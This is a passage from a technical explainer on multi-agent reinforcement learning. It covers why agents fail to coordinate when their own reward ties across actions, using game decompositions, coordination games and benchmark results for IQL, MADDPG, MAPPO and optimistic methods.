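Several refinements in the textbook leave this result unchanged.

- "Win or learn fast" varies the learning rate. An agent learns slowly if it earns more than an equilibrium policy would earn against the same partner, and quickly otherwise. Player 1 earns *q* with any policy, so it never counts as winning and always learns at the fast rate, but the fast rate multiplies a gradient of zero.
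- Generalised infinitesimal gradient ascent (GIGA) adds to each action's probability a multiple of what that action would have earned against the partner's actual move, then corrects the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. If Player 1's probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, Player 2 plays A and the step size is 0.1, they first become 0.4 and 0.8, and the correction returns them to 0.3 and 0.7.
- Regret matching favours actions that would have earned more in past rounds. Here no action ever would have, and in that case the textbook lets the agent use any probabilities at all.

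Many current systems use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. Independent PPO (IPPO) runs PPO separately for each agent. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) adds a centralised critic that estimates the value of the situation, but not of each action. MAPPO is meant for agents that share a reward. If each agent instead computes its advantage from its own reward, the expected gradient in Le and Ta's game is zero for both methods.

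The policies still change when the true gradient is zero, because PPO estimates its gradient from samples. Suppose Player 2 plays A with probability 0.7 and Player 1's critic correctly predicts an average reward of 0.7. Player 1's estimated advantage is then 0.3 in rounds when Player 2 plays A and −0.7 in the others, whatever Player 1 did. If Player 1 plays each action 50 times in a batch of 100 rounds, the average rewards for A and B will typically differ by about 0.09 through chance alone. The update favours whichever action happened to coincide more often with Player 2 playing A, and the next batch may favour the other one. The policies therefore drift, with no tendency towards (A, A).

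A critic that takes both players' actions as input can remove this drift. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which Albrecht and colleagues describe, subtracts from the value of the joint action the average value over the agent's own possible actions, with the partner's action fixed. For Player 1 that is *a*₂ − *a*₂, which is zero in every round. With an exact critic, the policy therefore stays where it started, and the agent remains indifferent between its actions.

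Policy gradients are known to get stuck in other games, but there the gradient usually vanishes only at particular points. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a game with a shared reward in which two players earn 10, 5 or 1 if they match on the first, second or third action, and −30 if they don't match. Players who have settled on the second action are stuck, because if either switches alone, the reward falls from 5 to −30. But players who start with uniform probabilities expect about −16.7 from the first action, −18.3 from the second and −19.7 from the third, so the gradient leads them towards the best outcome. In Le and Ta's game, the gradient is zero at every starting point, so a better start helps only because the starting policy is also the final one. Theorems that policy-gradient methods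 converge to Nash equilibria in certain games do not help either, for reasons given in the next section.

### Sharing actions or parameters

Le and Ta ask whether communication would help the players. Even if Player 1 learns Player 2's action before choosing its own, that action has already fixed Player 1's payoff, so Player 1 cannot use the information to earn more and its gradient is still zero.

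However, Player 2's gradient can be nonzero if it moves first and Player 1's policy happens to react to its action. Say Player 1's untrained network plays A with probability 0.55 after seeing A and 0.45 after seeing B. Player 2 then expects a reward of 1.1 from playing A and 0.9 from playing B, so its gradient points towards A. If the starting weights had produced the opposite reaction, the gradient would point towards B. Player 1 has no reason to change its reaction in either case, so whether sharing actions helps depends on chance.

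With parameter sharing, both players use the same network, which saves training time when agents have similar jobs. Le and Ta argue that the gradient remains zero, and this holds for the usual way of training a shared network. That method adds up one update per agent. Each update counts only how the agent's own action affects its own reward, treating the other agent's action as part of the environment. Both updates are zero on average, so their sum is too. A method that computed the full effect of the shared parameters on either return would instead lead the pair to (A, A). If both players have the same probability *p* of playing A, their expected returns are *p* and 2*p*, which both rise with *p*.

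### Entropy bonuses

Many programs reward randomness to keep agents exploring. They usually measure it by entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the agent always takes the same action. The agent then maximises its reward plus its policy's entropy multiplied by a temperature α.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when agents share a reward, each agent in the resulting equilibrium plays each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value averaged over what the other agents do. The same formula gives an agent's best policy against fixed partners when rewards are individual. In Le and Ta's game, the actions have equal values, so both players end up choosing uniformly at random, as they do with Boltzmann exploration in IQL.

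In most tasks, a lower α brings the policy closer to the best action, so programmers often reduce it during training. At a tie, α only affects how quickly the policy becomes uniform. When α reaches zero, the pull toward uniform disappears, and the policy stays uniform apart from sampling drift.

The bonus can help when actions have different values that the agents have not yet discovered. Liu and colleagues use a game in which two players share a reward of 5, 10 or 20 for matching on A, B or C. Starting from policies that play A with probability 0.6, MAPPO settles on the reward of 5, while their maximum-entropy method reaches 20 because it keeps trying the other actions. In the cross-wired flats, a resident who keeps trying both actions learns only that they are equally good.

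If both players receive the sum of the two payoffs as their reward, the same formula favours the generous action. At α = 0.5, Player 1 would play A with probability about 0.98 and Player 2 with probability about 0.88. Lowering α would bring both probabilities closer to 1.

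## Why an agent's own reward cannot point to the better outcome

The tie appears in IQL, MADDPG and plain policy gradients because of the payoffs, not because of anything the algorithms share. Game theory has a general way to separate the part of an agent's payoff that depends on its own actions from the part that doesn't.

### Splitting a game into three parts

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) proved that any game with finitely many players and actions can be written in exactly one way as the sum of three simpler games.

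- The potential part contains the interests that the players share. A single function of the joint action, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action.
- The harmonic part contains their conflicts. Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, is purely harmonic.
- The nonstrategic part contains whatever in each player's payoff depends only on the other players' actions.

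The nonstrategic part of a player's payoff is the average of that payoff over the player's own actions, with the other players' actions held fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, this average is −0.5 if the partner cooperates and −4 if the partner defects. Subtracting these averages from the payoffs leaves the strategic part, which is the sum of the potential and harmonic parts.

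| Joint action | Full game | Strategic part | Nonstrategic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Only Player 1 cooperates | −5, 0 | −1, 0.5 | −4, −0.5 |
| Only Player 2 cooperates | 0, −5 | 0.5, −1 | −0.5, −4 |
| Both defect | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −4, −4 |

In the strategic part alone, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and the best outcome for both players, so there is no dilemma. The nonstrategic part gives each player 3.5 more reward if its partner cooperates, whatever the player does itself. Adding the nonstrategic part leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium but makes it worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

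Candogan and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any game, one can change the nonstrategic part alone so that the pure equilibria, those in which nobody randomises, are exactly the Pareto-optimal outcomes. The strategic part therefore determines which outcomes are equilibria but not how good they are.

Le and Ta's matrix has no strategic part. Each player's payoff is the same for both of its own actions, so averaging over those actions gives the payoff itself, and subtracting that average leaves zero in every cell.

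The split depends on how the game is written down. *Decomposition of Games* (Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues, 2020) shows that listing one player's "tails" twice in matching pennies creates a nonstrategic part that the original game lacks, although the players' situation is the same. Doubling one player's payoffs can also change the split. Neither change matters for Le and Ta's matrix, because a player's own action has no effect on its payoff there, and listing an action twice or doubling the payoffs does not alter that.

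### Why the nonstrategic part does not affect learning

Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be an agent's payoff when it plays *a* and the other agents play *b*. Now add any function *f*(*b*) of the others' actions. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the value of each action changes from

Q(*a*) = E[*u*(*a*, *b*)]

to

E[*u*(*a*, *b*) + *f*(*b*)] = Q(*a*) + F

where F is the average of *f*(*b*). All agents choose at the same time, so F is the same for every action *a*. The addition raises or lowers all the agent's action values equally, and this has no effect on any of the methods in the last two sections when they work with correct values.

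- A greedy agent compares Q-values, and adding the same number to all of them changes neither their order nor which ones tie.
- Boltzmann exploration gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the temperature. Each of these terms grows by the same factor, exp(F/τ), which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1.
- A policy gradient gains the extra term F Σₐ ∇π(*a*), which is zero for the reason given in the last section.
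- A MADDPG critic rises by *f*(*b*). Its slope in the agent's own action stays the same, so the actor's update does too.

In Le and Ta's game, *u* is zero and *f* is the entire payoff, so an agent that learns in any of these ways behaves exactly as it would in a game with no rewards. This would be true even if Player 2's reward were 2,000 instead of 2.

The proof needs more care when the game has states. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two states, each nonstrategic by itself because no action affects the current reward. One state always gives 2 to Agent 1 and nothing to Agent 2, and the other does the reverse. The game stays in its current state if the agents choose the same action and moves to the other state if they choose different ones. The agents are in effect playing matching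 pennies over the next state, so their actions affect their own returns.

In a game with states, the invariance therefore holds only if the agent's action does not affect the later states, or the later actions of other agents, that determine the added reward. Repeating Le and Ta's matrix meets this condition if the partner does not react to earlier rounds, but not if the partner responds to generosity by being generous in return.

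### A one-in-four chance, whatever the rule

A tie-breaking rule can still reach the right cell, as always picking A does in Le and Ta's game, but the same rule would fail if the designer had labelled the actions differently. The game has four versions, because the generous action can be A or B for each player. In every version, Player 1 gets 1 if Player 2 is generous, and Player 2 gets 2 if Player 1 is generous.

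In all four versions, each player's two actions have equal values. Suppose both players respond only to differences between their own correct action values. These differences are zero in every version, so the players behave the same way in every version. Let P(*a*₁, *a*₂) be the probability that they end up playing *a*₁ and *a*₂. The best outcome is a different cell in each version, so the probabilities of reaching it in the four versions are P(A, A), P(A, B), P(B, A) and P(B, B). These sum to 1, so the average probability of reaching the best outcome is 1/4.

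| Generous action of Player 1, Player 2 | Both always play A | Each tosses a coin | Player 1 always plays A, Player 2 always plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| B, A | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B, B | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average chance of the best outcome | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The argument holds even if the players do not choose independently, and it holds for any starting weights, learning rate and random seed that do not depend on which action is generous. With *n* agents and *k* actions each, there are *k*ⁿ versions, so the average chance under any rule is *k*^(−*n*), the same as found earlier for random picks.

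The average total payoff does not depend on the rule either. Each action is generous in two of the four versions, so across the versions Player 1 averages 0.5 and Player 2 averages 1, the same as when both choose by coin toss.

This result gives the four versions equal weight, but real tasks may not be so balanced. If helping usually means doing something, and a program lists "do nothing" as its first action, a rule that picks the first action will reach the best outcome less than a quarter of the time.

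The proof also requires players to respond only to differences between correct values, and learners that estimate values from a few rewards don't always do this. For example, the coin-tossing IQL agents that started from zero reached (A, A) one time in three because a reward made them stick with their action. The proof does not cover learning rules like this, which use the size of the reward itself. A later section examines them.

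### Convergence theorems that hold but do not help

Leonardos and colleagues proved that independent learners converge in a broad class of games called Markov potential games. The players in these games move between states, and all of them share a single potential function. When one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs, that agent's expected return and the potential change by the same amount. Each agent's return is therefore the sum of the potential and a "dummy term" that depends only on the other agents' policies.

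If every agent climbs the gradient of its own return, the agents together climb the gradient of the potential. Leonardos and colleagues use this to show that the agents reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. With exact gradients, the upper bound on the number of updates grows as 1/ε², so making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100. When the agents estimate gradients from samples, the bound grows as 1/ε⁶, so the same change multiplies it by a million.

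Le and Ta's game meets the definition. Neither player can change its own return, so the potential is constant, and the returns *q* and 2*p* consist entirely of dummy terms. The theorem holds here only because every joint policy is already an exact equilibrium. Two players who start at (B, B) are therefore at an equilibrium before their first update, and they stay there.

Even when the potential varies, the theorem can also hold without leading learners to the better outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the potential is 0 if both players cooperate, 1 if one defects and 3 if both do. Gradient learners climb to the highest potential, where each receives −3 instead of the −1 they would get if both cooperated.

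By contrast, independent learning works well when an agent's own choice affects its own reward. Leonardos and colleagues tested eight agents that each chose one of four locations. An agent's reward was the number of agents at its location multiplied by that location's fixed weight. If more than four agents chose the same location, the game moved to a state with much lower rewards and stayed there until no location held more than two. In all ten runs, the agents learned to split four and four between the two most valuable locations, and to spread out evenly whenever they were in the bad state. An agent that chose a worse location lowered its own reward, so its gradient was not zero.

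Later work on convergence has the same limit. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) scores games by how close they are to a potential game. Common learning algorithms rarely converged in randomly generated games scoring below 0.4 and mostly converged in those scoring above 0.6. The score uses the decomposition by Candogan and colleagues and leaves out the nonstrategic part, which does not affect equilibria. It can therefore help predict whether learners will settle, but not whether they will settle on a good outcome.

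The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the social optimum, the outcome with the highest total payoff. Leonardos and colleagues leave open how to extend the known bounds on it to Markov potential games. No useful bound could cover all such games, because they include Le and Ta's game, where the best equilibrium is the social optimum, with a total payoff of 3, and the worst has a total payoff of 0.

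### Are exact ties too rare to matter?

The decomposition also supports the objection that exact ties like the one in Le and Ta's example are unlikely. A two-player game with two actions each has eight payoffs. Candogan and colleagues count four numbers that describe its nonstrategic part, three for its potential part and one for its harmonic part. In a purely nonstrategic game, the potential and harmonic numbers must all be zero, which has probability zero if the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range. Real actions also tend to use up resources, such as a robot's battery charge or a few seconds of time, and any resulting loss to the helper breaks the tie.

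Suppose that playing A lowers a player's own reward by *c*, because pressing the button in the cross-wired flats takes a little effort.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 1 − *c*, 2 − *c* | −*c*, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 1, −*c* | 0, 0 |

Whatever the partner does, a player earns *c* less from A than from B. The sign of *c* therefore settles the matter.

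| Cost of helping | Own-reward choice | Equilibria | Payoffs at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* below 0, e.g. −0.1 | A | (A, A) only | 1.1, 2.1 |
| *c* = 0 | none | every joint policy | anything from 0, 0 to 1, 2 |
| *c* between 0 and 1, e.g. 0.1 | B | (B, B) only | 0, 0 |

When *c* is between 0 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) lists the conditions. Mutual cooperation must give a player a higher payoff than mutual defection or cooperating alone, and twice that payoff must exceed the sum of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get. A player must also gain by defecting both when its partner cooperates ("greed") and when its partner defects ("fear"). With *c* = 0.1, Player 1 gets 0.9 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 for defecting alone and −0.1 for cooperating alone. These payoffs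 meet all the conditions, as do Player 2's. Above *c* = 1, Player 1 loses more from mutual cooperation than it gains, so (A, A) is no longer better for both players than (B, B).

When *c* is below 0, helping slightly raises a player's own reward, for instance through a small bonus, and self-interest alone leads both players to (A, A). The tie at *c* = 0 separates these games, which own-reward learners solve, from games with *c* above 0, in which they reliably end up at (B, B).

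Roesch and colleagues also measure a game's selfishness level. If every player receives α times the total payoff on top of its own payoff, the selfishness level is the smallest α for which a social optimum becomes an equilibrium. For the matrix above, it is *c*/(1 − *c*) for costs between 0 and 1, which is 0.11 for a cost of 0.1 and 1 for a cost of 0.5. At a cost of zero the level is zero, the same as when helping raises a player's own payoff. The measure does not distinguish these two cases because it only requires the best outcome to be an equilibrium, and at the tie all the bad outcomes are equilibria too. Any α above zero would break the tie in favour of A, and a later section covers remedies of this kind.

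The objection to Le and Ta's explanation is a good one. If helping lowers an agent's own reward, agents fail to help for that reason, and tie-breaking has nothing to do with the result. But the objection doesn't defend own-reward learning, because a small penalty for helping makes the outcome worse. The bad cell becomes the only equilibrium, rather than one possible result.

Small costs also take a long time to have an effect, so a near-tie can behave like a tie during training. The earlier IQL agent's two estimates each fluctuate around 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If helping costs 0.01, the estimate for A is still higher about 47% of the time, compared with 50% at an exact tie. The cost would have to be about 0.3 to reduce this to 2%. A policy-gradient learner with a step size of 0.01 lowers the probability of A by 0.0001 per update when the cost is 0.01, so going from a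 half to zero takes 5,000 updates even without noise.

### Where ties come from

Exact ties can be common because people write reward functions by hand and usually set most rewards to zero. The claim that ties have probability zero assumes randomly drawn payoffs. A typical sparse reward is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else, so two actions tie whenever they give the agent the same chance of reaching its own goal at the same time.

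An agent may be able to open a door for another agent. If it has already collected its only reward and is waiting for the episode to end, its return is the same whether or not it opens the door, so the two choices tie exactly. If it has not yet reached its goal and opening the door requires a two-step detour, discounting lowers its return. With γ = 0.99, arriving two steps later multiplies the return by 0.99², a loss of about 2%. A penalty for every step, which designers often add to encourage speed, would increase the loss. Whether opening the door results in a tie or a loss thus depends on when the agent reaches it and how the designer has written the reward. Le and Ta's claim that their matrix represents a wider class of tasks is right for the waiting agent, but not for the one that has to make a detour.

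Outside grid worlds, too, an agent can help others without losing anything itself. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gives the examples of sharing internal documents and adding missing context to a colleague's ticket. In the paper's test, ten copies of the same language model played for 20 rounds. Each agent started with different pieces of information and earned revenue by completing tasks that needed four pieces, most of which other agents held. An agent that sent a piece also kept it, so sending had no effect on its own revenue. All the agents were instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole group.

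To test whether agents were willing to help, Yadav and colleagues had the program make every request automatically, so that the agents mainly had to decide whether to answer. Of eight models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 99% as many tasks as a perfect team, Claude Sonnet 4 91%, OpenAI's o3-mini 17% and o3 15%. When the program instead answered all requests automatically, both OpenAI models completed more than 90%, so they could do the tasks but did not share the information.

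This shows that an environment can give an agent exactly the same reward for helping and for not helping, and that behaviour can then differ enormously between agents. It is not evidence about IQL or MADDPG, because nobody trained the models on this game's rewards, and their instructions gave them a reason to share. Yadav and colleagues also tried giving the sender a small bonus for each truthful piece of information, which corresponds to a *c* just below zero, and this improved the results of models that had been withholding information.

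## Other ties and coordination failures in shared-reward tasks

An agent can also settle on a bad outcome when its actions do affect its own reward. Researchers have studied such failures mostly in tasks with a common reward, and several are easy to confuse with the tie in Le and Ta's game. They differ in how Player 1's two actions compare when Player 2 plays A with probability *q*. The table gives Player 1's payoff for each pair of actions, with Player 1's action first.

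| Game | (A, A) | (A, B) | (B, A) | (B, B) | Value of A | Value of B | A is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and Ta's game | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | *q* | *q* | never |
| One good cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *q* | 0 | *q* is above 0 |
| Two good cells | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | *q* | 1 − *q* | *q* is above 1/2 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4*q* | 2 + *q* | *q* is above 2/3 |

In Le and Ta's game, Player 1 has no reason to play A, whatever Player 2 does. In the other games, Player 1 has a reason to play A if Player 2 plays A often enough.

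### Ties that exploration breaks

Suppose two people can lift a sofa only together, and each receives 1 if both lift (A) and 0 if either does not (B). If Player 2 always plays B, both of Player 1's actions are worth 0, so Player 1 faces an exact tie with a stable partner, as in Le and Ta's argument. The outcome (B, B) is also a weak Nash equilibrium that (A, A) dominates.

This tie lasts only while Player 2 never plays A. If Player 2 explores A 5% of the time, A is worth 0.05 to Player 1 and B is still worth 0. Gradient learners also escape the tie if Player 2 sometimes plays A. In the textbook equation for two players, Player 1's probability of A rises at a rate proportional to *q*, and an exact MADDPG critic has slope *a*₂ in Player 1's action. Both the rate and the slope are positive unless Player 2 never plays A.

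Two IQL agents that start at (B, B) with Q-values of zero take a little longer to switch to A. An agent that explores A alone earns nothing and no Q-value changes, whereas in Le and Ta's game a lone explorer strengthens its partner's preference for B. The agents switch once both explore A in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds at ε = 0.1, as in Le and Ta's game. B never earns a reward, so its Q-value stays at zero, below A's.

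The wait grows quickly as the reward requires more agents. Ten agents who each explore A 5% of the time all do so in the same round about once in ten trillion rounds, so in practice the tie is permanent. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) gives the example of ten agents on a 20-by-20 grid, which could have 10²⁶ states with about a million joint actions in each.

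Something similar may explain some poor results in tasks with rare rewards. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) trained four robots in a small warehouse where the team earned a reward only for a completed delivery. IQL reached a return of 0.72 and MADDPG 0.54, while MAPPO reached 49.42 but trained on ten times as many steps. The researchers attribute the failure of several methods to the rare rewards, but they also suspect that MADDPG's biased gradient contributed.

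### Several equally good outcomes

Two people who meet in a corridor can pass if both keep left or both keep right. In a game with the same structure, the reward is 1 at (A, A) and (B, B) and 0 otherwise. If Player 2 plays A with probability *q*, then A is worth *q* to Player 1 and B is worth 1 − *q*, so the two tie only if Player 2 plays each half the time. If Player 2 settles on any other policy, Player 1 does best by choosing the action Player 2 plays more often. In Le and Ta's argument, by contrast, a settled partner makes the tie exact.

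Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, tested this game with a reward of 10. If both agents explore uniformly at random, each agent's Q-values for its two actions converge to 5. With Boltzmann exploration at a falling temperature, small chance differences made one action more attractive, and the partner's response reinforced those differences. The independent learners coordinated quickly and reached each of the two good cells in about half the trials.

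Agents that know all the rewards in advance can still fail to coordinate. Each may play its part in a different optimal joint action, so that one keeps left and the other right. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is the difference between planning for a team and acting as a team. A central planner can find the right optimal value by treating the game as a single-agent problem over joint actions, but separate agents can't tell from that value which optimum to choose.

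Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, discussed solving this problem through conventions imposed by a designer or through learning. For example, the designer could give all agents the same numbered list of joint actions and have each agent play its part in the first joint action on the list that gives the highest reward. Because the agents share a reward, they all pick the same joint action.

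This convention can fail in Le and Ta's game because the players have different rewards. Player 1's two best outcomes are (A, A) and (B, A), while Player 2's are (A, A) and (A, B). Suppose the list runs (B, B), (B, A), (A, B), (A, A). Player 1 selects (B, A), the first of its two best outcomes, and plays B. Player 2 selects (A, B) for the same reason and also plays B. They end up at (B, B) and get nothing.

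Claus and Boutilier's penalty game makes a mismatch expensive. Both players receive the number in the cell, where *k* is zero or negative.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | *k* | 0 | 10 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays C** | 10 | 0 | *k* |

If each player values an action by the best reward it can bring, A and C are both worth 10 and B is worth 2. Players who toss a coin to choose between A and C get 10 half the time and *k* half the time. With *k* = −100, that averages −45, which is worse than the safe 2 from B. Claus and Boutilier saw this problem at *k* = −10 when agents explored according to each action's best possible reward. Agents that also weighted this reward by how likely the partner was to choose the matching action reached an optimum every time.

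Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, dealt with the mismatch by having each agent store its chosen action. Each agent raises a Q-value after a better result and never lowers it, and it replaces its stored action only when its highest Q-value in that state rises. If the pair first receives 10 at (A, C), both agents' highest values rise in the same round, so Player 1 stores A and Player 2 stores C. If the pair later receives 10 at (C, A), neither agent's highest value rises, so both keep their stored actions.

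The rule requires both agents to improve in the same round, which a common reward guarantees. In Le and Ta's game, Player 1 stores the action it was playing when Player 2 first played A, and Player 2 stores the action it was playing when Player 1 first played A. If both explore uniformly, they store (A, A) with probability 1/3, (B, B) with probability 1/3, and each of the other two pairs with probability 1/6. The expected total reward is 1.5, the same as if both players chose by coin toss.

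A different approach is to replace Nash equilibrium with a solution concept that always has exactly one solution. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) does this by modelling players who dislike risk and favour better actions without always choosing the best one. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where teamwork can break down if agents choose different Nash equilibria, agents with moderate risk aversion received about two to three times as much reward as partners trained on Nash equilibria. In Le and Ta's game, a player's two actions lead to the same distribution of payoffs, so each player would choose between them with equal probability, as with the entropy bonuses discussed earlier.

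### Relative overgeneralisation

Suppose we add a small penalty to the sofa game, so that both players lose 0.1 whenever one lifts alone. If Player 2 explores A 5% of the time, A is worth 0.05 − 0.095 = −0.045 to Player 1, and B is worth −0.005. The actions no longer tie, and Player 1 now has a reason to choose B, even though both players would do better if they lifted together.

Relative overgeneralisation occurs when an agent undervalues its part in a good joint action because it averages over partners who aren't yet playing theirs. The stag hunt is the standard example. Two hunters can catch a stag together (A), or each can hunt hares alone (B). In Christianos and colleagues' version, each gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3.

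Against a partner that chooses at random, A has an expected reward of 4 × 0.5 = 2 and B has an expected reward of 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.5. Player 1 therefore plays B more often, which makes A less attractive to Player 2, so Player 2 also shifts to B. They end up at (B, B), and tie-breaking plays no part in this. (B, B) is a strict equilibrium because a player who switches to A alone drops from 2 to 0.

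In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, the pair improves step by step and still stops short of the best outcome. The reward is common.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays C** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

Against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, Player 1's actions A, B and C average about 3.7, −7.7 and −6.3, so it moves to A. Player 2's average about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so it moves to C, and the pair receives a reward of 5. Player 2 then switches to B, which raises the reward to 6, and Player 1 responds with B, which raises it to 7. The best outcome, 11, requires Player 1 to play C and Player 2 to play A, but if either player switches alone from (B, B), both receive −30. If Player 2 mixes A and B, C is better than B for Player 1 only when Player 2 plays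 A more than about 47% of the time.

In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, agents took this path over about 2,500 rounds. They also proved that independent learners will almost surely reach an equilibrium if their exploration and learning rates shrink suitably. The proof does not guarantee that this equilibrium is the best one, so agents could still settle on the equilibrium with a reward of 7.

Relative overgeneralisation also affects the penalty game. Against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, A and C each have an expected reward of (10 + *k*)/3 and B has 2/3, so B, the safe action, looks best once *k* is below −8.

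### Optimistic learners

The problem comes from averaging over a partner's mistakes, so researchers usually give those mistakes less weight, and have proposed several ways to do so.

Lauer and Riedmiller's method, distributed Q-learning, ignores bad results entirely. In the stag hunt, its Q-values converge to 4 for the stag and 3 for hares, whatever the partner does on average. They proved that the method finds the best joint policy when the agents share a reward and the environment has no randomness. But random rewards can mislead it. If one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 10 once in a hundred tries and otherwise 0, the learner values the second at 10 after one lucky try, although its average reward is 0.1.

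Hysteretic Q-learning, which Laëtitia Matignon and colleagues published in 2007, uses a lower learning rate when decreasing a value estimate than when increasing it. With a rate of 0.1 for increases and 0.01 for decreases, the estimates against a random partner in the stag hunt settle around 3.64 for A and 2.91 for B, so the agent picks the stag. Lenient learners, which Liviu Panait and colleagues proposed in 2006, ignore most low rewards at first and gradually start to count them, eventually becoming ordinary averaging learners.

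None of these methods breaks the tie in Le and Ta's game. If Player 1 assumes the best possible partner, it expects a reward of 1 from either action, and Player 2 likewise expects 2 from either. If Player 2 plays A with probability 0.7, the hysteretic learner above values both of Player 1's actions at about 0.96, while a lenient learner's values for both start near 1 and fall to 0.7. Optimism removes the effect of a partner's mistakes, but here those mistakes reduce Player 1's reward equally whichever action it takes.

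Optimism also has side effects in neural networks. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a deep version of hysteretic Q-learning on Overcooked. The most optimistic setting produced the highest Q-values and the worst performance, because the network overestimated what its actions would earn.

They instead applied optimism to MAPPO by replacing every negative advantage with zero before updating the policy. The update then raises the probability of actions that went well without directly lowering the probability of those that went badly. In Le and Ta's game, the expected gradient is still zero because both of Player 1's actions have the same average advantage. For example, if Player 2 plays A with probability 0.7, Player 1's advantage is 0.3 when Player 2 plays A and zero otherwise, which averages 0.21 for either action.

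### Pareto Actor-Critic

Christianos and colleagues built the optimistic assumption into the training objective. Their algorithm, Pareto Actor-Critic (Pareto-AC), uses a centralised critic to estimate an agent's return for every joint action. For each of the agent's own actions, the algorithm finds the combination of the other agents' actions that gives this agent the highest return. It then trains the actor as if the others would play that combination, although the experience comes from what they actually did. In the stag hunt, this makes A worth 4 and B worth 3, so both agents learn to hunt the stag.

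This objective makes the critic overestimate returns, as in Q-learning with optimism. Christianos and colleagues reduced the problem by computing targets from several steps of real rewards. On a food-collecting task with a best return close to 1, targets using 2, 5 or 10 steps gave returns near 1, while one-step targets gave much lower ones. The search requires too much computation with many agents, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. A version that reduces the computation by adding up values for pairs of agents missed the optimum in a three-agent climbing game.

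Pareto-AC is designed for no-conflict games, which Christianos and colleagues define as games in which all agents have the same set of return-maximising joint policies. Le and Ta's game does not meet this definition, even though the players' interests never clash. Player 1's return is highest whenever *q* = 1 and Player 2's whenever *p* = 1, so only (A, A) is best for both.

A definition that required only one shared best outcome would include the game, but this would not help Pareto-AC, which assigns a value of 1 to both of Player 1's actions and 2 to both of Player 2's. The actors therefore get no gradient towards (A, A).

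The experiments with individual rewards also leave out ties. Christianos and colleagues trained agents on all 21 structurally distinct two-by-two no-conflict games in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes, which excludes Le and Ta's game. Pareto-AC reached the Pareto-optimal equilibrium in all 21 games with all five random seeds. IQL did so consistently in 18, though 15 of the 21 games have only one equilibrium. The three games in which IQL fell short all resemble the stag hunt.

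### Results on the climbing and penalty games

In a 2020 benchmark, Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms on the two matrix games with a common reward. Each episode lasted 25 rounds, so the best possible return was 275 in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game. They ran each algorithm with five random seeds and reported the highest average return at any evaluation during training. IQL and MADDPG trained for 250,000 steps, and the methods that learn only from fresh experience, such as MAPPO, trained for 2.5 million.

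With *k* = 0, all nine algorithms scored about 250 in the penalty game, so two equally good outcomes did not stop them from coordinating. With *k* = −25 or lower, all nine scored about 50, the return from playing the safe cell every round. This fits the threshold of −8, below which B is the best action against a random partner. Zhao and colleagues later used the same games to test optimistic MAPPO.

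| Algorithm | Source | Climbing game (best 275) | Penalty game, *k* = −100 (best 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Papoudakis and colleagues | 195 | 50 |
| MADDPG | Papoudakis and colleagues | 170 | 50 |
| MAPPO | Papoudakis and colleagues | 175 | 50 |
| Optimistic MAPPO | Zhao and colleagues | 275 | 250 |

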